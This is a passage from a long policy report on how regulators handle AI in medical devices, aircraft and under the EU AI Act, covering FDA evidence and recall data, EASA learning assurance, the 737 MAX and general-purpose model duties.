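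The figure of 34 is a minimum, because the method misses any trial that the FDA's summary page doesn't link to. The other 1,323 devices weren't necessarily untested when they reached hospitals. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 devices. But these studies were often modest. Among the 305 devices for which Lin and colleagues could tell how the maker had collected its data, 252 relied entirely on existing records. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300.

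Makers have often checked that their software reads images correctly, but very rarely whether patients do better. Three devices out of more than a thousand have been checked for patient benefit, which is too few to establish whether accuracy on old images reliably predicts it. A few dozen well-chosen trials could establish this for whole categories of devices at once. Requiring a large trial for every device would be excessive.

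### What recalls do and do not measure

Recalls are another way to judge how well the FDA's review works. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices. Each pairing of a recall with a device counted as one event, so a single fault could produce several events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

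Part of that difference may arise because many AI devices had been on sale for only a year or two, which left no time for a late recall. The same study's survival figures account for this and still show that recalls are most common in the first year. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in that year, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

It is less clear that better testing before sale would have prevented the recalls. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Raw figures from Ren and colleagues look similar, with makers recalling 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study, 7.2% of those with missing information and 2.6% of those with a study.

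However, devices that include physical equipment are recalled far more often than stand-alone software (12.1% against 2.1%). Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty, but not for hardware. Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and other characteristics, and found that devices with missing information had 1.39 times the recall hazard of devices with a study, with a range of 0.84 to 3.52 that includes no difference. Their statistical model deliberately shrinks weak associations, though, so it may understate a real one. A link between thin evidence and recalls is plausible, but these studies don't establish it.

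Recalls also capture only some kinds of failure. Lin and colleagues list the reasons for 113 recalls of 40 devices, and many are ordinary equipment faults, such as a weak battery, a probe handle that could crack, and grease that left spots on head scans. Three quarters of the recalls involved software, but mostly ordinary software faults, such as a program that might bring up another patient's images. Only one entry, for a program whose low sensitivity delayed diagnosis, clearly describes AI that performed its task poorly.

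A recall happens when somebody notices a fault and traces it to the device. If a program misses a faint tumour and the radiologist misses it too, the case looks like ordinary bad luck and nobody files a report. A low recall rate can therefore mean that devices are safe or that nobody is finding the failures. Road crashes get noticed whether or not the carmaker is looking for them, so Waymo's injury figures are more informative than anything available for medical AI. The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to adapt its reporting system to problems such as bias and declining performance, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

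High recall rates are ambiguous too. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But the companies may also sell more units of each device and keep better track of complaints. Either would produce the same pattern.

### The case for light review before sale

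Patients go without a useful device while it is in review. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay access to beneficial tools and discourage investment. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance and so has a stake in how devices are regulated, points out in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that a study before sale examines one version of the software on one group of patients, months before launch. Such a study can also bankrupt a small company that has no revenue yet. Monitoring after sale covers the version in use and the patients it is used on, and it can catch failures that nobody predicted.

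A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Imagine a tool that saves 100 lives a year if it works and costs 100 lives a year if it is harmful. A two-year trial would reveal which. If the tool works, the delay costs 200 lives. If it is harmful, the trial saves 100 lives for every year that the harm would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Let p be the chance that the tool is harmful and T the number of years it would take to notice without a trial. The trial is worth its delay when

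100 × p × T > 200 × (1 − p)

If harm would go unnoticed for ten years, the trial is worthwhile when p is above about 17%. If monitoring would reveal the harm within one year, p has to exceed 67%. With good monitoring, light review is often better even for a tool with a substantial chance of being harmful.

Monitoring of these devices after sale is not very good. At the end of the study by Lee and colleagues, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved. MedTech Dive reported that device companies and their lobbying groups have also opposed universal requirements for monitoring after sale, preferring existing quality controls and a risk-based approach. That approach is sensible for low-risk software, but a company has a weak case for providing less evidence before sale if it also resists collecting more afterwards.

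The FDA has said before that data collected after a device goes on sale could make up for some uncertainty about its effectiveness. In the commentary *Regulating a Moving Target*, device regulation specialist Lenz (2026) writes that the agency has been reluctant to accept this trade-off in practice. The FDA raised the idea again in August 2026, this time for generative AI.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

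Most authorised AI devices do one narrow job, such as marking suspicious areas on a mammogram. A generative model produces text, images or other content, accepts almost any question and may answer the same question differently on different days. In September 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services said that the FDA had not authorised any device that used a generative model. Innolitics describes a partial exception from December 2025, a product by the company UpDoc in which a language model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions. The department and Innolitics may define generative AI devices differently.

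The FDA published its discussion paper on 18 August 2026, with 26 questions for the public. It proposes to judge the risk of each function on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, from offering information, through directing someone to do something, to acting under supervision or entirely alone. The other is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong answer. Innolitics reports these examples from the paper:

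| What the software does | Lower consequence | Higher consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Directs a person's action | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts on its own | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The second axis keeps the scheme from treating all autonomous software as dangerous and all advice as harmless. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not lower its rating. Software for patients may rank higher than the same software for doctors, because patients are less able to spot an error. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a chatbot may start with general information and become more directive as a conversation goes on. A test of only the first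 reply would miss the riskiest part of such a conversation.

The FDA borrows loosely from physician training in its approach to evidence before sale. Medical examiners can't test a student on every possible patient, so they test a sample of skills and then watch the student at work. The software would first undergo benchmark tests of safety, clinical skill and whether performance stays consistent across rephrased questions, dialects and patient groups. A program would fail for missing an emergency and could also fail for sending everyone to hospital.

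Clinical confirmation would come next, and the FDA lists five methods for it. The maker could run the software on past patients' records, run it in a working clinic with its output hidden from the staff, hire actors to play patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or run a prospective study. Low-risk devices might need only the less demanding methods. The FDA also asks what the software should have to match, according to the law firm WSGR. One candidate is the care a patient would otherwise receive. That may be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all, so a chatbot could help such a patient even if it is worse than a cardiologist.

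The comparison with physicians has limits. Examiners can test a small sample of a student's skills because human abilities tend to go together. They can safely assume that a student who can adjust insulin for a patient with failing kidneys can also read a thermometer, but nobody can assume this of a language model. The model may also have been trained on the test questions, a problem the FDA acknowledges for public benchmarks. A flaw in a model also appears wherever the model is used, whereas a doctor's bad habit affects one practice. The analogy fits best for supervision and repeated assessment after qualifying. Lenz adds that most of the proposed methods are familiar ones under new names, and that the paper doesn't address how a maker should first define an acceptable answer for software whose answers vary.

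The FDA also asks whether AI agents need extra checks. An agent plans and carries out several steps by itself, often using other software, which leaves people fewer chances to catch a mistake. One proposed test is whether the agent stops for human approval before taking an irreversible step.

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a basis for discussion, not policy. It leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers and which functions count as medical devices. According to Covington, the FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and key guidance followed only years later. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported that the public sent hundreds of comments on the new paper. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical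 devices*, reported that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

### TEMPO: patients before authorisation

Some generative AI is reaching patients through Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO), a pilot programme that the FDA announced in December 2025. A maker can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements while the maker collects performance data on its device. These can include authorisation before sale and the rules on informed consent and ethics review, according to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*. The maker must be based in the United States. The device must not present a potential for serious risk, and it must treat a condition in one of four groups, which include diabetes, chronic pain and depression. The FDA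 expects to choose up to about ten makers for each group and expects them to apply for authorisation eventually.

TEMPO is tied to a new payment scheme run by Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, so participants can earn money during the trial period. In July, the FDA (2026) named Dexcom, a maker of glucose sensors, as the first participant. Another participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone using an AI voice.

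Newberger (2025), in *You Better Move Fast*, a post on a blog about FDA law, welcomed the TEMPO pilot as overdue but doubted its legal basis, because it was unclear whether the statute allows the FDA to let one company sell without authorisation while requiring it of a competitor with a similar device. Newberger also found it odd that a maker might have to seek permission for a product that doctors were already using and Medicare was paying for. The FDA had also recently warned the public that nobody could be sure an uncleared blood pressure monitor was safe or effective, yet the pilot covers high blood pressure.

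The FDA could cite a 1985 Supreme Court ruling, in a case about the FDA, that courts should generally leave decisions not to enforce a law to the agency responsible. This would make a lawsuit against TEMPO difficult. But the ruling concerned a refusal to act, and a standing programme that selects companies for exemption may be harder to defend.

A bigger worry is the design of the evidence. The FDA asks applicants for performance goals and a statistical plan, but its published list doesn't include a comparison group. Depression often lifts without treatment, so if half of Limbic's patients felt better after six months, nobody could tell how many would have improved anyway. TEMPO is still a reasonable way to learn, since it covers perhaps forty makers and no high-risk devices, provided that the FDA is willing to remove products that perform poorly.

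### A general-purpose model inside a certified product

The FDA authorises a device for an intended use, meaning a stated task for stated patients and users. A general-purpose model has no such intended use, and its developer sells it to law firms and programmers as well as to device makers. Under the approach in the discussion paper, the FDA would assess the finished product as patients or doctors will encounter it. This is the right thing to test because instructions, reference documents and filters all change how a model behaves, so a high score for the model alone would show little about the app built on it.

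An authorised medical device can become less safe when the AI model it is built on changes. Suppose the FDA authorises an app in January that advises people with heart failure and runs on another company's model. In June the model's developer releases an update that gives shorter answers, because its business customers wanted them. The app now asks fewer follow-up questions and misses a patient's worsening breathlessness. The app's maker changed nothing, and the model's developer had not considered heart failure. A change control plan is little help, because it covers changes that the device maker can specify in advance.

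The FDA asks how makers should detect such updates and respond to them. A maker can negotiate for advance notice and for access to a fixed version, although developers eventually retire old versions. It can also rerun its tests automatically. In 2024 Innolitics proposed doing this every night to detect unannounced changes to a supplier's model. This costs little and would catch any failure the tests cover, but it would protect the man with heart failure only if the tests include a patient like him.

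Another proposal is a foundation model master file, in which a model's developer would give the FDA confidential information about the model's training data, its known failures in health care and how updates would be announced. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compared this to a gel capsule maker telling the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug companies that use the capsule. The comparison is imperfect because a capsule, unlike a foundation model, has few properties, and a chemist can measure them. The file would also be voluntary, and the FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Device makers probably account for too little of a frontier developer's business to insist on disclosure.

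Intended use also determines which products the FDA reviews. Nearly a quarter of language model users in one survey said they had used one for mental health, MedTech Dive reported, but general chatbots fall outside the FDA's review because their developers don't sell them for that purpose. The FDA therefore supervises an app built with safeguards and marketed for therapy more closely than a chatbot that millions of people use in the same way. NHTSA's equipment rules created a similar anomaly by subjecting the robotaxi without pedals to more federal scrutiny.

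Governments cannot address every risk from AI in medical devices by improving device review. Fifty devices might depend on one model, and a single bad update could affect all of them on the same day. The FDA keeps a separate file on each device and could act against each one, but it has no general authority over the model, and its device reviews do not test the model for dangerous capabilities. Another body has to examine the model itself, and the European Union has already placed duties on model providers. That body could save device regulators some work by keeping a public record of versions, updates and known faults. The FDA would still need its own reviewers to judge whether a particular device is safe for a patient with heart failure, because an examination of the model could not establish that.

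## Machine learning in aircraft

Hospitals and robotaxi companies already use machine learning widely, but aviation authorities have allowed almost none of it in the cockpit. In October 2025 AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. Aviation's safety targets are too strict to check by testing, and the method engineers use instead assumes that people designed the software.

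### One failure in a billion flight hours

Certifying an aircraft system starts with a list of the ways it could fail. Engineers rate each failure by the harm it would do, and the rating determines how rare the failure has to be, as Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, explain. For large passenger aircraft the scale is roughly this:

| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Assurance level |
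|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: the aircraft is lost, usually with most people aboard | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous: a few people die, or the crew can barely cope | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major: the crew's workload rises sharply, with possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No effect on safety | none set | E |

The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them. The 100 was a guess, and the target applies to each failure separately, so the total risk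 for an aircraft can be higher than one in a billion per flight hour.

Being 95% confident of meeting that target takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, according to the failure-free formula. One aircraft flying continuously would need about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft would still need 340 years, and strictly speaking the count would start again whenever the software changed. Aircraft makers therefore cannot fly enough to measure catastrophic failures the way Waymo could measure injuries from its driving.

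For hardware, engineers get round this by testing parts separately. A few thousand hours of testing can show that a sensor fails less than once in 1,000 hours. If three such sensors fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Running the same software on three computers gives no such protection, because all three will make the same mistake at the same moment.

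### Tracing every requirement to code

Aviation authorities therefore look at how carefully developers built the software, instead of asking for a measured failure rate. The assurance level in the table determines how much care they expect. The standard for this work is DO-178C, which was written by an international industry committee and is accepted by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It sets 71 objectives for software at level A and 26 at level D.

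The main discipline is tracing between requirements and code. Suppose an aircraft must warn the crew if they descend low with the landing gear up. A software requirement specifies that a horn must sound when the height is below 500 feet and any wheel is not locked down. A programmer writes a few lines of code for that requirement, and a tester checks them at 499 and 501 feet, with each wheel up in turn. Reviewers then trace each requirement to its code, to find anything missing, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Code with no requirement might do something nobody asked for, so the developers must remove it or justify it.

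The tests must also cover the code. Level C requires them to run every statement at least once. Level A requires them to show that each condition can change the result by itself. For the horn, this takes three tests: low with the gear up, which should sound it, and low with the gear down and high with the gear up, which should not.

Nobody has shown that all this work keeps failures to one in a billion hours. The argument for it is that airliners have flown for decades with very few accidents in which software departed from its requirements.

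### What goes wrong with a trained network

A neural network that recognises runways runs as ordinary code, mostly a short loop that multiplies and adds. Its ability to recognise a runway comes from its weights, which may number in the millions. A training program adjusted these weights until the network's answers matched the labels on a set of pictures. Reviewers can trace the loop to a requirement such as "multiply these numbers correctly", but no line of code or single weight corresponds to the requirement "recognise a wet runway at dusk".

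The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* states that "those links are broken". Coverage tests also stop being useful. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, point out that a single test, even one using an irrelevant image, can achieve 100% coverage of a network because every input exercises every neuron to some degree. Analysing failures in advance is harder too, since engineers may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour until it happens.

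Once training has stopped, the network will normally give the same answer to the same picture. The FAA calls such a system "learned", and distinguishes it from a "learning" system, which keeps changing in flight and so might no longer behave as it did when it was tested. Both authorities are starting with learned systems, which engineers can test as finished products.

### EASA's method, applied to a runway camera

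EASA (2026) sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. Level 0 systems gather information that doesn't feed into decisions. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems take decisions or actions under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A camera system that outlines the runway on a pilot's display would be Level 1. If it steered the approach while the pilot supervised, it would be Level 2, and a cargo drone that landed itself would be Level 3. These levels are separate from the A to E scale, and a system that only gives advice can still be dangerous if the advice is bad enough.

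Such a camera was one of EASA's first test cases. The agency and the Swiss company Daedalean studied visual landing guidance, then a camera that detects other aircraft. EASA used the findings in its first guidance on machine learning, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project*. The following example uses invented figures but follows EASA's steps.

The developers first define the operating domain, the conditions in which the system has to work. They might choose paved runways in daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres and a normal angle of descent. This is difficult because they must also decide less obvious cases, such as whether the camera has to cope with a runway half covered by cloud shadow or one with fresh black tyre marks over the painted numbers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) criticises the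 lack of further guidance for developers on how to define the domain, and proposes a method.

The domain then determines what data the developers need. If the system has to work on wet runways in low sun, they need enough pictures of those conditions, with the runway edges marked correctly. They also need separate pictures for the final test, preferably from airports that don't appear in the training data. Otherwise a network could score well by memorising the hangars beside each runway.

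EASA calls its process for training and testing learning assurance. This is the planned work of showing, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network will perform well enough on new inputs. Engineers usually draw conventional software development as a V, which goes down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA adds a second V for handling the data, training the model and checking the trained model, which makes a W.

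EASA also wants a numerical limit on how badly the network could do on new inputs. Suppose the camera finds the runway in all of 3,000 test approaches. The developers can then be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one approach in 1,000, provided that real approaches resemble the test ones. The test approaches might contain a million video frames, but successive frames show almost the same scene, so they aren't a million independent tests. With one approach per flight hour, a failure rate of one in 1,000 is acceptable only for minor failures.

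The rest of the safety has to come from the system around the network. A monitor could compare the camera's outline with satellite navigation and a stored map, and blank the display if they disagree. If the monitor misses one wrong outline in 100, and its mistakes are independent of the camera's, a wrong outline reaches the pilot about once in 100,000 approaches. That rate is acceptable for a failure classed as major but 10,000 times too high for one classed as catastrophic. The monitor also stops working if somebody jams the satellite signal, which is when a pilot would most want the camera. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told the aviation writer Scerri about a 130-kilometre test flight that used no satellite signal and finished with the company's optical landing guidance.

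Next, the developers move the finished network from the computers that trained it to the small computer on the aircraft, and show that the move hasn't made the network perform worse. If they later change that hardware, they must work out which parts of the evidence to redo. The aircraft also records data so that investigators can reconstruct what the system did.

EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". A pilot who looks out of the window on a clear day will notice if the display outlines a taxiway instead of the runway, but may stop checking after 500 correct approaches. The developers therefore have to show that pilots understand the display and its limits, can override it, and have time to do so. They also have to provide a detailed explanation of the system for engineers and investigators, and a simpler one that pilots can use while landing.

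Even a camera that passed all these steps couldn't yet take over the landing. EASA said it would at first accept only networks trained in advance on labelled examples, and would allow none in components at level A or B. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers also can't claim a lower level for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

### Draft rules and a late standard

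Most of this method is still guidance or proposal. EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly to apply the EU's general AI law to aviation. They set common requirements for assurance, human factors and ethics in systems at Levels 1 and 2. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply these requirements to particular fields of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that, as of September, EASA had published neither its responses to the comments nor the second proposal.

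The guidance has moved faster than the rules. In June EASA (2026) published a draft that extends the guidance to Level 3 systems and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Comments closed on 12 August. The draft addresses aircraft with nobody at the controls, while the rules for a camera that advises a pilot remain unfinished.

The detailed engineering standard is later still. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and its American counterpart SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019. The committee published a list of the problems in 2021 and a set of definitions in 2024. A first ballot on the standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. At that point the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324*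 (2025). In early December 2026 the standard was still unpublished, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed it as a draft due on 31 December, with supporting documents due in June 2027.

When the standard does appear, it will apply only up to level C, and only to networks that were trained on labelled examples and have stopped learning. The committee has left other techniques to a second edition and has not agreed on how to handle levels A and B. EASA and the FAA both took part in the work, but both have reservations. EASA worried, correctly, that the standard would come too late for its own rules. The FAA thinks the standard focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on how the finished network performs.

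The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned systems, because the rules require a system to do its job without unacceptable hazards and don't prescribe how engineers build it. But it lacks a way for applicants to show compliance, since assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance", according to its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning. So it agrees on the evidence with each applicant, project by project, and hopes to generalise later.

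Collins Aerospace went first with a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. The company chose this function for its low risk, since the pilot makes the decision and a bad recommendation mostly wastes fuel. The FAA still required the full evidence for level D, including a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data, and test results. The agency acknowledges that it can't rely on conventional aviation experience here, so it has hired a chief adviser on machine learning and several certification specialists who know AI.

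Working from real projects keeps the FAA's demands practical, but each agreement takes specialists' time and binds only one applicant. EASA's general rules could serve every applicant, but its officials have to write them with little experience of approved systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues worry most that companies will have to satisfy both authorities separately, which could make machine learning too expensive to certify. Manufacturers would naturally make this complaint, but it is reasonable, because duplicate reviews would also occupy two sets of scarce experts.

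Products have been late as well. Daedalean's traffic detector spots other aircraft for the pilot of a small plane. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company expected approval by early 2025. In June 2025 it was still working with both authorities towards approval at level C, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025), and in October it still had no approval.

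### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation's older method can also fail, and its worst recent failure involved no machine learning. Boeing gave its 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was close to stalling. MCAS used one sensor at a time. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it. If Boeing had rated it "catastrophic", the rules would not have allowed a design in which a single faulty sensor could cause it.

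In October 2018 a bad sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the crew lost control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The FAA had delegated many of the checks to Boeing employees, who act on the agency's behalf under American law. Delegation makes sense because the FAA can't employ enough engineers to review every part of an airliner, and the people who know a design best usually work for its maker. But they also work under its deadlines. During development Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and important FAA officials didn't know how powerful the system had become. In a later settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control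 over the employees who do delegated work.

The software met its requirements, so tracing each line of code would not have exposed the fault. The mistake was in the severity rating, which depended on a guess about how quickly frightened pilots would react. Learning assurance relies on the same kind of guess. Someone who rates a wrong runway outline as minor because the pilot will look out of the window makes an assumption much like Boeing's, and more test data about runways will not correct it.

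### Two readings of aviation's caution

Aviation may be progressing slowly because safety requires it. On this view, the authorities have found a real gap in the evidence and are right to hold back until somebody fills it. The runway camera's test results support their caution, since a perfect score on 3,000 approaches still left it far short of the strictest target. Airline passengers also lose little by waiting, because airliners are already very safe with conventional software. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' body quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, considers "black box" systems unsuitable for such uses and sees no reason to accept less understanding of a system because it is labelled "AI".

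The FAA rejects the comparison between AI and pilots, whom authorities license after examinations and supervised flying even though nobody can trace their decisions to written requirements either. It tells its staff and applicants to treat AI as an algorithm and never as a person, because software malfunctions in ways that people don't. This sound reasoning limits the comparison with pilots just as it limits the FDA's comparison with physicians.

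The other reading is that aviation's method works only for narrow systems that change slowly. Each step for the runway camera required a single task, a fixed network and conditions of use that the developers could describe in advance. A general-purpose model meets none of these requirements, which makes it hard to copy aviation's rules for frontier models. The slow pace of standard-setting is a problem even for narrow systems. The joint committee has spent seven years on a standard for one kind of machine learning at the lower assurance levels. Luettig and colleagues concluded that certification would have to support the continuous evolution of AI. EASA has observed that the high standards push some applicants back towards AI built on explicit rules and knowledge. That may be good engineering, or it may mean giving up functions that only a trained network can perform.

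Caution in approving a system can make flying less safe when the alternative is poor. The pilot of a small plane often looks for other traffic alone, while also navigating and talking on the radio. A camera that missed one aircraft in ten could still prevent collisions, as long as the pilot kept looking. Both authorities allow for this in principle by asking for less evidence where less is at stake. For small drones, the FAA thinks level D may be enough even for systems whose failure could mean losing control of the aircraft. But so far the principle has done little to help a company that has waited years for approval of a traffic detector.

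The second reading seems right about the method. Testing against a defined domain can't work where nobody can define the domain, and more staff at EASA wouldn't change that. The first reading is right about the more basic point that an aviation authority can refuse approval. Applicants have to produce the evidence before they carry passengers, and if nobody knows how to produce it, the system doesn't fly. Refusal is tolerable partly because airlines can operate without machine learning in the cockpit. A company whose whole product is a trained model would lose much more from a refusal, and would probably fight it harder.

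General-purpose models may have more influence on aircraft through their use in design than through their use in the cockpit. If a model writes conventional avionics code, reviewers can still trace each line to a requirement. Xcert AI, a finalist in a competition that EASA held in September, helps engineers with certification work itself. EASA holds that a tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. That is sensible if the check really is independent. If a model misreads the requirement for the landing-gear horn, then writes both the code and the tests for it, the faulty code will pass.

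## The EU AI Act: one law for products and for general-purpose models

Product regulators judge a finished car, scanner or aircraft, and none has general authority over the AI model inside it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, covers both products that contain AI and general-purpose models. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start on different dates. The Act places strict duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems, which are AI systems used in a listed field or a regulated product. It also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and these are heaviest for models that pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm arising from the capabilities of the most powerful models.

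### High-risk systems and conformity assessment

An AI system can be high-risk because of the field it is used in, such as recruitment, credit scoring or policing. It can also be high-risk because it is a product that needs an outside check under EU product law, or a safety component of one. In a lift, software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component, but software that only shortens waiting times is not, unless its failure could hurt somebody.

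The maker of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, use suitable training data, document how it works, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A conformity assessment checks whether the maker has done so. The maker of a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans, for example, already has to bring it to a notified body, usually a private organisation that a national authority has approved to assess medical devices. Under the Act, the notified body examines the AI requirements in the same assessment. It might check whether the training scans came from enough different scanners and patients. The maker of recruitment software assesses its own product. Among the listed fields, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can need a notified body.

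A word like "appropriate" gives an assessor little guidance, so the Act relies on harmonised standards, which are technical documents that spell out how to comply. If a maker follows them, its product is presumed to conform. Some product laws also let a maker that has applied the relevant standards save money by checking its own product instead of using a notified body. If the product contains high-risk AI, the maker can do this only if it has also applied standards or official specifications covering all the AI requirements, so the option isn't available until those exist.

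### Why cars, aircraft and now machinery are handled separately

The Act lists product laws in two sections. The AI requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Most of the Act doesn't apply to products covered by Section B, such as cars, trains and aircraft, but the Commission has to take the AI requirements into account when it writes rules under the sector's own law. EASA's draft rules of November 2025 are an early example.

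The Act treats cars and aircraft separately because public authorities approve them against detailed technical rules, many of them agreed internationally. If a car needed one approval under UN Regulation 185 and another under the AI Act, the two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same software. Separate treatment avoids this, but "take into account" is a weaker instruction than "apply". Passengers also benefit only when somebody writes the sector's rules.

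Medical devices nearly moved to Section B in 2026. Medical Device Network reported that the European Parliament voted for the move by a large majority on 26 March. According to MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, the Council, which represents the member governments, wanted the AI requirements to keep applying directly, and its position prevailed. The European Union enacted this outcome in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

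The same law did move machinery to Section B, and it requires the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law by August 2028. The official justification is the "specific nature of machinery", but the same reasoning could apply to medical devices. The division between the sections now seems to result as much from bargaining as from any principle about which products need their own regime.

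Device makers got a partial concession. Where device law already gives equal or better protection, the Commission can limit the matching AI Act requirement, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. This arrangement may not last, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the primary framework for AI devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Parliament was due to vote on the revision of device law in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

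### What developers of general-purpose models must do

Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For language models, a common estimate of the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and falls just below the line. With 20 trillion tokens it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ and falls above it. The extra text doesn't suddenly make the model dangerous. The threshold only picks out models that somebody should examine.

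Developers of such models must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. They must then reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyberattacks and harm to fundamental rights, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

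Nobody has to approve a general-purpose model before release. The developer assesses its own compliance and the regulator checks afterwards, much as NHTSA does with American cars. NHTSA checks cars against standards that specify a test, while the detail on how to comply for AI models comes mostly from a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. A developer can rely on the code to show how it complies, but following it doesn't create the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

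The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the model duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Both parts of the Act apply when a company builds a general-purpose model into a high-risk product. The model's developer and the product's maker must then agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. The duty would help the maker of the heart-failure app whose supplier changes the underlying model, whereas the equivalent American proposal, a master file at the FDA, would be voluntary. But the duty does not require the model to stay the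 same, and for medical devices it starts only in August 2028.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed, and why standards were late

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed fields were due to begin. It moved the dates for high-risk systems and left those for models alone:

| Duties | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
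| High-risk systems in listed fields | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
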